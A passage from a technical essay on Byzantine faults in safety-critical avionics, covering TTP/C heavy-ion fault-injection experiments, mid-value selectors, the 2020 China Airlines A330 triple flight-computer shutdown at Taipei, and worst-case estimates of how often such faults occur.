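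A transmitter whose timing drifts has to cross the band where receivers disagree, much as the Shuttle's failing diode passed through the range where its receivers differed. Narrowing the band shortens the crossing but doesn't prevent it. If the transmitter gains half a microtick per round, it takes twelve rounds to cross a band of 6 microticks and two rounds to cross a band of 1. Widening the window doesn't prevent the crossing either, because it only moves the window's edges.

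A signal that rises too slowly can cause the same split even if the clocks agree perfectly. A receiver registers the start of a message when the voltage on the line crosses its threshold. A healthy signal rises so quickly that receivers with thresholds of 1.3 and 1.5 volts register it at almost the same time. Suppose a fault, such as unwanted capacitance on the line, slows the rise to one volt per microtick, and the voltage starts to rise 18.6 microticks after the expected time. The receiver with the 1.3-volt threshold registers the message at 19.9 microticks and accepts it, but the one with the 1.5-volt threshold registers it at 20.1 and rejects it. Inspecting the clocks would not reveal the problem, because the timing error comes from an electrical fault.

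### TTP/C and its membership service

The chip in the radiation tests ran TTP/C, a protocol in Kopetz and Bauer's architecture. According to NASA, developers designed TTP/C for cars with electronic controls instead of mechanical links, and its low cost also attracted aerospace users. The first controller chip appeared in 1998, and Kopetz and Bauer report that Honeywell selected the architecture for flight control in 2000.

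TTP/C handles agreement in the protocol so that application programmers do not have to. Each node keeps a membership list, with one bit per node to record whether that node's latest message was valid. The sender includes its list in the CRC calculation for every message. If the receiver's list differs, the CRC check fails and the receiver discards the message as if it were corrupt. Two nodes that disagree about a third therefore cannot communicate with each other.

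Another rule, clique avoidance, deals with a network that has split into groups, or cliques. Before transmitting, each node counts the messages it accepted and rejected over the past round, counting its own as accepted. It may transmit only if it accepted more than it rejected. Otherwise it stops transmitting and tries to rejoin later. The rule should leave the majority running and stop the minority.

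These mechanisms work for the faults their designers had in mind. Pfeifer and von Henke (2007), who used a computer to check proofs about the architecture, call the assumption behind them an optimistic fault hypothesis. It allows a faulty node to miss messages, or to send bad ones that all the other nodes recognise as bad. A message at the edge of the window breaks this assumption because some nodes may accept it while others reject it.

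### The heavy-ion experiments

The European Union funded a project called FIT (Fault Injection for TTA) to look for weaknesses in the architecture by deliberately introducing faults. Its record on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists simulation, software that corrupts stored data, disturbances at the chip's pins, and bombardment with heavy ions. *Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol* (Sivencrona, Johannessen and colleagues, 2003) describes the bombardment experiments, which connected four or five nodes to a shared bus and irradiated one of them. The chip was a prototype of the first generation, TTP-C1.

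The ions came from radioactive decay and flipped bits at random in the chip's registers and memory. NASA reports "many thousands" of runs, several of which ended in system failures due to Byzantine faults. In most of these failures, the ions had corrupted the registers that hold the chip's time base, so the chip transmitted slightly too early or too late. Sivencrona and colleagues found that some of the inconsistencies involved values instead of timing, and saw signs that the number of nodes affected how vulnerable the network was. *On the Design and Validation of Fault Containment Regions* (Sivencrona, 2004) describes failures of this type as "earlier known only from theory".

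### How one early message splits five nodes

Sivencrona, Persson and Torin work through a case with nodes A to E, which send in alphabetical order. B is faulty and transmits at the edge of the window. D and E accept its message, while A and C reject it and remove B from their lists.

C sends next. Its list no longer includes B, so its message fails the CRC check at B, D and E, and they remove C. When D and E send in turn, their lists include B but not C, so A and C reject both messages. The table shows the counts each node makes just before its slot.

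| Node about to send | Accepted | Rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C, D, E, A | B | sends |
| D | D, E, A, B | C | sends |
| E | E, A, B, D | C | sends |
| A | A, C | B, D, E | falls silent |
| B | B, D, E | C | sends |
| C | C | D, E, B | falls silent |

Within about one round, the healthy nodes A and C have shut down, while the faulty node, B, is still transmitting. The protocol has also confirmed B's message. After sending, a TTP/C node compares its list with those of the next two senders. B's list didn't match C's, but it matched D's once B had removed C, so under the protocol's rules C counts as the faulty node.

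As with the Shuttle's vote-out rule, a faulty sender has caused healthy receivers to be excluded. The TTP/C rule at least takes account of the majority, but it only restores agreement among the remaining nodes and does not identify the node that caused the split. In *Protocol Membership in Dependable Distributed Communication Systems*, Sivencrona, Johannessen and Torin (2003) attribute the behaviour partly to overly strict constraints in how the protocol uses membership to handle faults.

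### When the fault persists

If B's timing fault is transient, this outcome may be tolerable, because A and C rejoin and the network has five working nodes again. If B is in the minority, the rule silences B, the faulty node.

But a corrupted time-base register can stay corrupted. Suppose B transmits slightly earlier in the next round, and E's clock is a little slower than D's. D accepts the message and E rejects it. E then rejects D's message as well, because D's list includes B. E has now accepted only its own message and rejected two, so it stops transmitting, and D is the only healthy node left of the original four. If A and C manage to rejoin, B can split the group again. The same can happen if B was in the minority and its designers programmed it to rejoin after a failure.

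NASA reports that this happened in the FIT tests. Several times, the faulty chip kept dividing the remaining nodes until the system failed.

The clock synchronisation algorithm on its own would have tolerated the fault. It takes the timing deviations of the four most recent messages, discards the lowest and highest, and averages the other two. Suppose a node measures deviations of −19, −2, 0 and +2 microticks, where −19 comes from the faulty sender. A plain average would be −4.75, but the algorithm discards −19 and +2 and gets −1, which is within the range of the healthy nodes. In TTP/C, however, clock synchronisation depends on the membership service, and NASA identifies this dependency as the reason the algorithm could not help. Once the membership lists differ, nodes that could have kept the same time no longer accept each other's messages.

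Researchers later reproduced the effects in software by deliberately corrupting the same parts of the chip. They traced the original failures to flipped bits in either the time-base registers or the memory that holds the controller's program. Blanc Clavero describes a case in which a single flipped bit in the register that holds a node's clock correction made the node transmit early but still inside the window. In each round the other clocks moved a little towards it, until the slowest healthy node was too far from the faulty one and the network expelled the healthy node. A shift of −1, as in the example above, does no harm once, but it can add up if it recurs.

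Blanc Clavero also found that the majority of nodes can shut down while the minority keeps running. She studied stray pulses that reach the bus just before a message is due, when fast nodes have opened their windows and slow nodes have not. In a five-node example, A, B and C detect the pulse while E is sending, and D does not. B and C count two rejections, one for the pulse and one for the message that follows it. After they also reject D's message, neither has more acceptances than rejections, so both stop sending. A receives nothing from them, gets no confirmation of its own last message, and also stops. Only D and E keep running. If a network with an even number of nodes splits exactly in half, every node can shut down.

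Some of the shutdowns in the project had causes other than Byzantine faults. Blanc, Gracia and Gil, in *Experiences during the Experimental Validation of the Time-Triggered Architecture*, injected thousands of faults into a simulated model of the first chip. Between 1 and 3 per cent of the faults that took effect led to a failure in which all nodes stopped transmitting. In the case they analysed, every receiver correctly rejected the same bad message, so the fault was symmetric. A mistake in the implementation of clique avoidance caused the shutdown, but only when the bad message was the first one sent. The manufacturer, TTTech, corrected the mistake in the next chip, and 1,000 simulated faults in each of the units they tested then produced no such failure.

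### What later versions changed

Most of the changes to the chip itself made corrupted timing less likely. According to NASA, later controllers use parity bits, which reveal a flipped bit in a stored word, and keep their internal program in read-only memory, which radiation is less able to alter. Blanc Clavero reports that a later version of the protocol also doubled the receive window and made the sender wait until all the receivers' windows should be open. These measures remove some causes of bad timing, but a message can still arrive at the edge of the window. On a shared bus, she saw stray pulses cause receivers to disagree with both the first-generation chip and its successor in use.

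Sivencrona, Persson and Torin proposed changing the rule for assigning blame. A node still rejects a message that is 20 or more microticks off, but it also flags the sender of any message that is more than 10 off. If the healthy clocks differ by less than 10 microticks, a message that one healthy node rejects must be more than 10 microticks off at all the others, so they have all flagged its sender. When C then sends a list without B and the CRC check fails at D, D removes B, the flagged node, from a copy of its own list and repeats the check, which now passes. D then accepts C's message and removes B from its actual list, so the group loses only its faulty member.

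In a simulator that replayed timing faults logged during the heavy-ion tests, the algorithm kept the network synchronised in every case, and usually only the faulty node dropped out. The network sometimes lost a second node as well, when that node's clock was so far off that it had not flagged the bad message. The method therefore depends on how closely the healthy clocks agree, which designers can control better than the timing of a broken transmitter.

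Another approach is to change the wiring. In *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture*, Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues (2003) repeated the heavy-ion and software experiments on a star-shaped network, in which a central guardian checks every message before passing it on. The faults that had spread on the bus did not spread in this network.

### From a prototype to systems in service

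The experiments show that ordinary random bit flips can produce Byzantine timing faults, and that one such fault can bring down a network even when its protocol was built for safety-critical use. They do not show how likely this is in an aircraft. Irradiation is meant to cause far more bit flips than a chip would normally have, so converting several failures in many thousands of runs into a rate per hour would require knowing how often the same bits flip in service.

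In his summary of the fault-injection work, Kopetz reports that when each node had a local guardian to block transmissions outside its slot, roughly 1,000 nodes fell silent for every one that failed in some other way. In an earlier project without any such device, the ratio was about 50 to 1. From the experiments, he sets an upper limit of one non-silent transient failure per node every 100,000 hours. That limit is far above the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so a designer who relied on it alone could not ignore these failures. But it covers all non-silent failures, and only some of those look different to different receivers.

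The results also come from one prototype on one kind of bus. A chip with parity and read-only program memory will have fewer corrupted registers, and a network with a central guardian will respond differently to those that remain. But heavy-ion tests produce only some kinds of timing fault. Blanc and colleagues note that poor oscillators and degraded performance can also make healthy clocks drift apart, and they strongly recommend testing protocols with disturbances at the edges of the transmission window, because faults become asymmetric there.

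## Channels that sample the same input at different moments

In the Shuttle and TTP/C cases, a fault made a signal arrive too weak or at the wrong time. Healthy channels can also get different values from a good signal if it is changing and they sample it at different moments. On 14 June 2020, a mismatch of this kind shut down all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 as it landed in Taipei.

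A flight computer samples its inputs, calculates its outputs, and samples the inputs again a fraction of a second later. Suppose two channels each sample the position of a rudder pedal every 40 milliseconds but run on separate clocks. One channel's latest sample can then be up to 40 milliseconds older than the other's. If the pilot pushes the pedal fast enough to cover its full travel in 0.4 seconds, the pedal moves a tenth of its travel in 40 milliseconds, so one channel may work with a reading of 50 per cent and the other with 60, each correct when it was taken.

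When two channels sample a smoothly changing input at different moments, their readings can differ by at most the input's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between the samples. This limit does not apply to an on-off input. When the wheels touch the runway, one channel can register the aircraft as on the ground while the other still registers it as in the air. If the aircraft then bounces for 30 milliseconds, one channel may sample during the bounce while the other samples only before and after it and so misses it.

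The delay drifts. If the two clocks differ in speed by ten parts per million, the delay grows from zero to 40 milliseconds in about 67 minutes, then starts again from zero. The channels may be almost in step during a short test and nearly a full cycle apart on a later flight.

Designers could run every channel from one clock, but a fault in that clock could then stop them all. They could give each channel its own clock and have the channels exchange messages to stay synchronised, as TTP/C does, but that protocol can also fail. Or they could leave the channels unsynchronised and accept values that differ by less than a set limit. That limit must be loose enough to allow for the differences between healthy channels when the input changes quickly, but tight enough to reveal a real fault.

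### Mid-value selection that blocks healthy inputs

Mid-value selection, which takes the middle of three values, does not need identical inputs, so it suits unsynchronised channels. According to NASA, many systems in service combine it with fault detection that blocks inputs that look bad. A paper by Stephen Osder used such a design to show how a single selector can fail. NASA uses the same design to show how several selectors working in parallel can end up in lasting disagreement.

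In this design, each selector compares every input with its own previous output. If an input differs from that output by more than a limit, called epsilon, the selector replaces it with zero, the middle of the valid range. This is meant to help the selector survive a second failure. A plain selector with three inputs masks one bad value, but it outputs a bad value if two inputs are wrong on the same side of the good one. If the selector has already set the first bad input to zero, its output after a second failure always lies between the good value and zero, which is sometimes good enough.

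Suppose epsilon is 1 degree. Input X1 reads +0.9, X3 reads −0.9, and X2 wavers around zero before starting to fall. Selector P samples X2 at +0.2 and passes that value on. X3 is 1.1 degrees from P's output, so P blocks X3. Selector Q samples X2 a moment later, at −0.2. X3 is within 1 degree of that value, but X1 is 1.1 degrees away, so Q blocks X1. The table shows what follows if a blocked input stays blocked.

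| X2 | P picks the middle of | P's output | Q picks the middle of | Q's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | +0.9, +0.2, 0 | +0.2 | 0, −0.2, −0.9 | −0.2 |
| −0.5 | +0.9, −0.5, 0 | 0 | 0, −0.5, −0.9 | −0.5 |
| −1.2 | +0.9, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, −1.2, −0.9 | −0.9 |

At first both selectors choose X2, and their outputs differ only because they sampled it at different times. By the last row, P has blocked X2 as well, because X2 has moved more than 1 degree from P's output, which is stuck at zero. P has now rejected the two inputs that agree with each other and kept the one that differs. Two of its three inputs are set to zero, so its output will be zero regardless of the third input's value. If X2 and X3 both move to about −6 degrees, Q will follow them, and the two selectors' outputs will be about 6 degrees apart.

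A third selector that sampled X2 at exactly zero would have blocked nothing, since the inputs on either side were only 0.9 away. NASA considers a lasting three-way split highly unlikely, and in this example the third selector would join Q as soon as it sampled X2 at −0.2. The two-way split outlasts the brief sampling difference that caused it, because each selector stored the result of its comparison and kept applying it. A common variation replaces a blocked input with the selector's last output instead of zero. That avoids the jump towards zero, but P and Q would still have blocked different inputs.

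### An input voter with a machine-checked proof

Tests can easily miss a failure that depends on two samples falling on either side of a limit, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (AP, Babu and John, 2025) describes a voter for avionics designed together with its proof, using Rocq, a program that checks each step of a proof. The Indian Space Research Organisation partly funded the work through a project on the navigation processor of a crewed launch vehicle.

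Each cycle, every redundant unit sends the voter a measurement and a report of its own health. A healthy unit's measurement may be off by up to a fixed δ, so two healthy units can differ by up to 2δ, and only a larger difference is evidence of a fault. The voter compares the units with one another, not with its own previous output as in NASA's example. If the unit it relies on has a temporary fault, the voter repeats the last good output and reports how old it is. It permanently isolates a unit only when the fault has persisted for a set number of cycles.

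AP and colleagues also showed that no such voter can be sure of catching a faulty unit whose error is 3δ or less, where δ is the error allowed in a healthy unit. Suppose δ = 1 and one unit reads 8 while all the others read 6. If the true value is 7, every unit is healthy. If it is 5, the first unit is off by three times the allowed amount. The readings are the same in both cases, so comparing them cannot expose the fault. To be sure of catching every error of more than 3δ when up to *k* units may be wrong without reporting it, the voter needs at least 2*k* + 1 units that report good health. With only four units, two of which may be faulty, readings of 5, 5, 9 and 9 would leave the voter unable to tell which pair is good.

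The proof covers a single voter with synchronous inputs. AP and colleagues assume that the hardware receiving the readings works, and they leave Byzantine faults out of their model. The proof therefore doesn't cover the failure in NASA's example, which takes at least two selectors. If a designer put copies of the proven voter into three unsynchronised channels, each copy would handle its own readings correctly, but the copies could still disagree because each keeps its own fault history. Suppose the voter permanently isolates a unit after five bad cycles in a row, and a disturbance ends just as the channels are taking their fifth sample. One copy counts five bad cycles and isolates the unit, while another counts four and keeps it. A proof that ruled this out would also have to cover the exchange of readings between the copies.

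### The landing at Taipei

China Airlines flight CI202 left Shanghai Pudong with 76 passengers and 11 crew and landed at Taipei's Songshan Airport at about 17:49 local time. The runway was wet and, according to World of Aviation, 2,600 metres long. After touchdown, three systems that help stop the aircraft did not work: the thrust reversers, the automatic brakes and the ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings to press the wheels onto the runway). The pilots braked manually and stopped about 30 feet (9 metres) before the end. Nobody was hurt, and the aircraft was not damaged.

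The Taiwan Transportation Safety Board found that all three flight control primary computers had stopped working almost simultaneously during touchdown. The thrust reversers, ground spoilers and automatic brakes depended on those computers. The Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, reproduces the Board's findings on the cause.

Each of these computers has a command channel and a monitor channel, which separately calculate how far the rudder should move. If the two results differ by more than a threshold, the computer treats itself as faulty and hands control to the next computer. This protects the aircraft from a computer that miscalculates the rudder order.

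A control law is the rule that turns the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. The A330 has different lateral laws for flight and for the ground, and its computers switch between them at touchdown. According to the investigators, the difference between the command and monitor channels' rudder orders exceeded the threshold because this switch coincided with pedal inputs from the pilot and an unusually large time difference between the two channels.

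An example with invented figures shows why it could take all three. Full pedal gives 20 degrees of rudder under the ground law and 12 degrees under the flight law, and the threshold is 5 degrees. The command channel has just sampled the pedal at 60 per cent and has switched to the ground law. The monitor channel's sample is 40 milliseconds older, so it reads the pedal as 50 per cent and is still using the flight law.

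| What differs between the channels | Command channel's order | Monitor channel's order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal reading only (both on the ground law) | 12° | 10° | 2° |
| Control law only (both with the pedal at 60%) | 12° | 7.2° | 4.8° |
| Both | 12° | 6° | 6° |

Only the last case exceeds the threshold. If the pilot had left the pedals centred, both laws would have produced a zero command, and the delay between the channels would have made no difference. Explanations of the incident have emphasised different rows of this table. According to Daniels's (2021) summary of the report in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a message to a system safety mailing list, the two channels had read different input values. Michael S. (2021) started the German newsgroup thread *A330* because he could not follow the official explanation. Another participant replied with an article from The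 Register that attributed the conflict to the rudder's different response under the two laws.

The first primary computer failed, and control passed to the second and then to the third. The time difference between the command and monitor channels happened to be large in those two as well, and each shut down in the same way. At touchdown, all three computers went through the same switch of law with the same pilot moving the same pedals, so of the three conditions, only the delay between the channels could vary from one computer to the next. These shared conditions weaken the usual argument for redundancy, which a Taipei Times (2020) opinion piece made a month after the landing, that the three computers were unlikely to fail at the same time because they work independently.

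The A330's three computers shut themselves down, as Driscoll prefers, rather than excluding one another as the Shuttle's did, but the aircraft still lost all three. Self-shutdown depends on both halves of a computer using the same inputs. Otherwise, a healthy computer can fail its own check.

### The new computer standard

FlightGlobal reported that an early official bulletin told pilots to consider diverting if they had doubts about the landing distance, and to change promptly to an alternate system or manual braking if the automatic brakes were unavailable.

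Airbus later developed a new standard of the primary computer and published instructions for installing it in April 2025, almost five years after the landing. *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0208* (2025), issued by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), made the upgrade compulsory for a list of A330-941s within 12 months of 8 October 2025. EASA said it was responding to the loss of all three primary computers at touchdown, caused by "undue triggering" of the comparison between command and monitor rudder orders. It did not name the flight, but its description matches CI202. The directive does not cover the aircraft at Taipei, which was an older model, the A330-302.

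The directive specifies the new standard by its part designation and does not explain how the comparison has changed. EASA invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025 and received none.

### Whether it was a Byzantine failure

Daniels identified the incident as a Byzantine Generals problem as soon as the final report came out, and in his 2022 paper he argued that Lamport's solution would have prevented it. Driscoll agreed with him on the mailing list, in *A real-world Byzantine failure* (2021). Menon and Rainer (2022) also cite the incident as a real occurrence of the problem. The investigators described it in their finding as the undue triggering of a monitor.

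The incident fits Driscoll's definitions in most respects. The observers at Taipei were the command and monitor channels of each computer, and they got different information about the pedal, the control law, or both. Each computer relied on its channels agreeing and stopped working when they disagreed.

Whether the CI202 event was Byzantine depends on what "fault" means. Lamport and colleagues introduced their problem as one of "malfunctioning components", but no component malfunctioned on CI202. The pedal was where the pilot had put it, and each channel calculated correctly from what it had read. If "fault" means only broken hardware, the event was not Byzantine.

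That reading would also exclude the Shuttle's laboratory split, which NASA counts as Byzantine even though it arose because a technician had fitted working resistors of the wrong value. Engineers commonly treat a design mistake as a fault. The A330's designers allowed the two channels to drift so far apart in time that a normal landing could push the difference between their orders over the threshold. If that counts as a fault, CI202 meets the definition, and counting it is more consistent with how the Shuttle case is classified. This is compatible with the investigators' phrase "undue triggering", which describes what the monitor did, while "Byzantine" describes why the two channels had different data to compare.

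The name engineers give the problem affects how they repair it. If they see an over-sensitive monitor, they will raise the threshold, reduce the delay between the channels, or require the difference to last longer before the computer shuts down. If they see a failure of agreement, they will instead make the channels agree on their inputs before calculating anything.

Driscoll wrote that he and his colleague Brendan Hall had correctly predicted what kind of fixes would be recommended. In his view, such fixes make a recurrence less likely by an amount nobody can measure and leave the underlying problem in place. He contrasted the A330 with the Boeing 777's cockpit system, which his team designed to cover Byzantine faults fully.

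His objection is weaker for inputs that change smoothly. If the designers blended the flight law into the ground law over one second instead of switching at once, then with the invented figures above, two channels 40 milliseconds apart would differ by at most 4 per cent of the gap between the laws, or about 0.3 degrees at full pedal. The moving pedal could add up to 2 degrees, which would still keep the total below half the threshold. This total is a firm upper limit if the pedal's speed and the delay also have firm limits. Even a fix that only made mismatches rarer could help considerably, because all three computers have to fail. If the delays in the three computers vary independently, making each mismatch ten times rarer makes the triple loss a thousand times rarer.

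On-off inputs are harder to limit in this way. Suppose the software restarts its landing logic after any bounce longer than one second. One channel may time a bounce at 0.99 seconds and the other at 1.01, and they then follow different rules, even if the delay between them is tiny. A comment quoted in the newsgroup thread describes elevator computers shutting down one after another for this reason, but it doesn't identify the flight or include any evidence. Driscoll's argument holds for decisions of this kind. A shorter delay makes the split rarer, but the channels must agree on the input or the decision to eliminate it.

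Two channels can agree without extra nodes when neither is faulty, because the 3*m* + 1 rule requires extra nodes only to cope with faulty ones. A safe method is for both channels to sample, exchange their readings, check that these are reasonably close, and then apply the same rule to the same pair of numbers. This is safer than having the monitor channel copy the command channel's reading, because it would also copy any error in that reading, and the monitor channel exists to catch such errors. Both channels would also have to start using the result in the same cycle, since otherwise one could still change to the ground law before the other. Under these conditions, Daniels's claim that Lamport's solution would have avoided the incident is sound.

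*Another instance of the Byzantine Generals problem?* (Daniels, 2023) discusses an incident, described in Airbus's safety magazine, in which agreement on an input would not have been enough. After landing and selecting reverse thrust, the crew decided to take off again. Each engine had its own control computer, which received landing gear data from a separate unit. The computer for engine 2 registered the aircraft as on the ground and commanded its reverser to stow. The computer for engine 1 registered the aircraft as in flight and sent no stow command. Engine 2 went to full power while engine 1 stayed at idle, and the aircraft veered left. The crew climbed away and landed safely with engine 1 inoperative.

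If the two computers had agreed at every instant on whether the aircraft was in flight, the split would have been less likely but still possible. A pilot can move one thrust lever a fraction of a second before the other, so one computer could act just before the agreed state changed and the other just after. Daniels concluded that the computers would have to agree on the action, in this case whether to stow and lock the reversers.

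CI202 may not have been the first such event on an A330. According to Daniels's summary, the final report treated the failure as unusual and previously unseen. Driscoll replied that Hall had recently found a report describing an earlier Byzantine failure in service among the same A330 components, though the report did not identify it as Byzantine. He gave no date, flight or title and said only that he and Hall might write a paper about it, so his remark is the only source for the earlier case so far.

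## How often Byzantine faults occur and which incidents count

Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of Byzantine faults for aircraft in service. Airlines know how many hours their aircraft fly, but nobody has a reliable count of the faults, because some cases are never published and some well-known incidents are called Byzantine on weak evidence. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003) state in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* that Byzantine faults occur far more often than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Loveless and colleagues also put the rate much higher than that, but neither group gives a figure.

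### A laboratory prototype and an airliner fleet

The highest reported rate comes from a Honeywell prototype of the late 1970s, the Multi-Microprocessor Flight Control System (MMFCS). According to Driscoll and colleagues, it had a Byzantine failure about every 50 seconds. Its control loop ran 20 times a second, so about one loop in 1,000 failed. The cause was a marginal physical layer: the circuits and wiring carried signals close to the limit of what the receivers could read.

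That is 72 failures an hour, but it is little guide to the rate on aircraft in service, because a production aircraft with such a poor data link would fail its tests long before delivery. The prototype still shows that Byzantine failures don't require unusual damage. A link with a good margin when new could lose it through ageing or heat and then behave as the prototype did.

The other observation comes from an airliner fleet, in which a series of Byzantine failures "threatened to ground all of one type of aircraft". Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at the University of Bielefeld, reproduced the passage about it in RISKS Digest (2005), an online forum on computer failures. In theory, the system had enough redundancy to tolerate at least two Byzantine faults, but its designers had not built it to handle them. Each fault knocked out two or three supposedly independent units at once. The fleet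 was a few days from being grounded when engineers found a fix they could install in time. Driscoll and colleagues do not name the aircraft type, and Ladkin notes that the details are not public.

The calculated probability that random hardware failures would have disabled the units simultaneously during the reporting period was 5 × 10⁻¹³ for two units and 6 × 10⁻²³ for three. After several such incidents, the engineers ruled out chance and concluded that the problem was systematic.

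These figures rule out independent failures but do not identify the cause. A software error shared by all the units or a surge on a common power supply could also disable two or three at once. Readers cannot examine the evidence, so they have to take the diagnosis of a Byzantine fault on trust. The case is still a good warning about reliability calculations. Ladkin concludes from it that failure rates for random hardware faults are a poor guide to how often design faults will cause trouble.

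### A worst-case calculation

Designers who lack a measured rate of Byzantine faults can calculate an upper bound from the chip failure rate. Suppose a fault containment zone holds nine chips, each of which fails once in a million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour). The zone's chip failure rate is then about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. For a system with four such zones, the rate is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure every 28,000 hours.

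The rate of Byzantine faults must be lower than this chip failure rate, because a Byzantine fault looks different to different observers, and many failed chips fall silent or send everyone the same wrong value. Nobody knows what share of chip failures is Byzantine, so the table shows the result for several assumed shares. The last column is for a fleet of 500 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day.

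| Byzantine share of chip failures | Byzantine faults per hour | Average time between faults in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 days |
| 1 in 100 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 15 years |
| 1 in 36,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 550 years |

To meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour without any protection, a designer would need evidence that fewer than one chip failure in 36,000 is Byzantine. The fault-injection results that Kopetz summarised are far from providing this evidence. Even in the better of the two projects, about one node failure in 1,000 was not silent. This figure does not directly give the share of chip failures that are Byzantine, because only some non-silent failures are Byzantine and the figure describes whole nodes under artificial faults.

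Adding a fifth zone to the calculation raises the bound to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, because the new zone is one more place where a Byzantine fault can start. Adding redundancy without protecting against such faults therefore increases exposure to them. The bound covers only broken chips and leaves out cracked diodes, wrong resistors and design mistakes like the one behind the CI202 landing, so it is not an upper bound on Byzantine faults from every cause.

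Some of these faults will do no harm because they affect data that no functions have to agree on. Still, the middle rows are consistent with Daniels's remark in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320* that Byzantine failures are rare but "seem to keep happening". A fault that a single aircraft is unlikely ever to have can still occur every few years in a large fleet.

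### What a designer's experience can show

Driscoll estimates that a mid-career designer has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience, which limits the faults that designer is likely to have seen. If a fault occurs at random at a steady rate of *r* per hour, the chance of not seeing it in 5,000 hours is e^(−5000*r*). That chance is 99.95 per cent for a fault that occurs once in ten million hours, and still 61 per cent for one that occurs once in 10,000 hours, which is far too often for a flight control system.

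A designer who has seen no Byzantine faults in about 5,000 hours of observation can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is 6,000 times the looser of the two usual targets, 10⁻⁷ per hour, and 600,000 times the stricter one, 10⁻⁹ per hour. Driscoll points out that a popular airliner type accumulates more than 5,000 flight hours within a few days.

Designers also see very few of the units that fail in service. According to Driscoll, 90 per cent of the failures are transient, so the unit passes when a technician tests it again and never goes back to the manufacturer. Airlines repair or scrap most of the rest, and the manufacturers' failure analysts are not the people who design the next system. Technicians are especially likely to miss a Byzantine fault. If two healthy computers disagree because a third unit sent a weak signal, a technician who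 tests the computers will find nothing wrong with them.

Reading about other people's failures could make up for some of this, but Driscoll thinks few such accounts exist. He believes the main reason is that engineers don't think a fault they see once in a working lifetime is worth reporting, even though a 40-year working lifetime includes less than 10,000 hours of hands-on experience. Organisations also dislike admitting failures. Repair staff see the most failures, but they hardly ever write papers and usually know only the symptoms. A report of a single fault fills only one or two pages, which is too short for most journals and conferences. Online forums such as the RISKS Digest accept short reports, but Driscoll considers most of them hearsay and too vague to be useful.

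Byzantine faults are under-reported, though nobody can say by how much. The published cases also depend heavily on a few people. Driscoll and his co-authors are the source for the MMFCS, the nearly grounded fleet and much of the Shuttle evidence, and he designs systems that tolerate Byzantine faults. This work gives him access to cases that others never hear about, but also a professional interest in the subject. Independent investigators have documented the Taipei landing but not the nearly grounded fleet.

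### Why persistent faults come in clusters

At an average of one fault in ten million hours, parts may break millions of hours apart, but a broken part usually stays broken and can keep causing errors. The Shuttle's cracked diode weakened 25 messages a second, and an irradiated TTP/C chip with a corrupted clock register could split its network repeatedly.

Clustering matters because many systems tolerate one bad message and act only on the second or third in a row. In the MMFCS, about one loop in 1,000 failed. If those failures had been independent, two consecutive failures would have occurred about once in a million loops, or every 14 hours. But a transmitter that has become too weak can produce two consecutive errors in a fraction of a second. Waiting for a second error therefore protects well against random noise but poorly against a failing part.

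Faults can also cluster in particular units. In 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, suddenly pitched down over the Indian Ocean after a sensor unit began sending wrong values in short spikes. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), units of this model had failed this way only three times in over 128 million hours of operation, but two of the three occurrences were in the same unit, two years apart. The ATSB thought it likely that only a few units had a similar hardware weakness. If so, the average of one occurrence in 43 million hours was far too low for those units and too high for the rest.

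### Whether full protection is worth its cost

Protection against Byzantine faults uses resources on every flight, even though the fault may never occur. The 3*m* + 1 rule requires extra nodes, and the computers have to send more messages and wait for them. Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues note in *IGOR* that existing methods make the computers agree on their sensor data before they start to calculate. This delays every output, which worsens control of the vehicle.

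Driscoll says that the designers of the Boeing 777's flight controls discovered the Byzantine problem too late, when the data network no longer had enough spare capacity for a full exchange, in which the computers pass on to one another what they received and vote on the copies. They settled for a mechanism that resembles signed messages, but it is harder to prove that its protection is complete. Driscoll's account qualifies John Morgan's recollection that the builders of Boeing's airliners had known of the problem since 1986 and designed for it.

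Ladkin argued in 2005 that a complete solution to Byzantine faults needs so many processors and so much computing time that any solution engineers consider practical will probably be partial. He said engineers should therefore study their particular system to find where protection helps most and which problems they can ignore.

It is hard to decide which faults to ignore. Designers who leave out the ones they think rarest are relying on rates that nobody has measured. They have a better basis for the decision if they consider the consequences of a fault, as spacecraft designers do when they protect crewed vehicles but leave many satellites unprotected. If a Byzantine fault occurs 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, as in the second row of the table, a satellite that operates for ten years has about a 3 per cent chance of experiencing one, while a crewed spacecraft on a 200-hour mission has a chance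 of about 1 in 14,000. The satellite is over 400 times more likely to have the fault, but the fault could kill someone only on the crewed spacecraft.

The argument for protecting crewed vehicles therefore holds even if Byzantine faults are rare, because the worst-case calculation shows that their rate could still exceed a very strict target.

### The Malaysian 777 of 2005

Counting cases also means excluding incidents that do not belong. The test is whether different observers received different information from the same source.

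On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing after leaving Perth when its displays indicated that it was flying both too fast and too slowly. The aircraft pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth. Ladkin discussed the incident in connection with Byzantine faults later that month, but said he did not yet know whether it fitted one of the types that Driscoll and colleagues had described. The Australian news site Crikey later called both this incident and Qantas 72 Byzantine.

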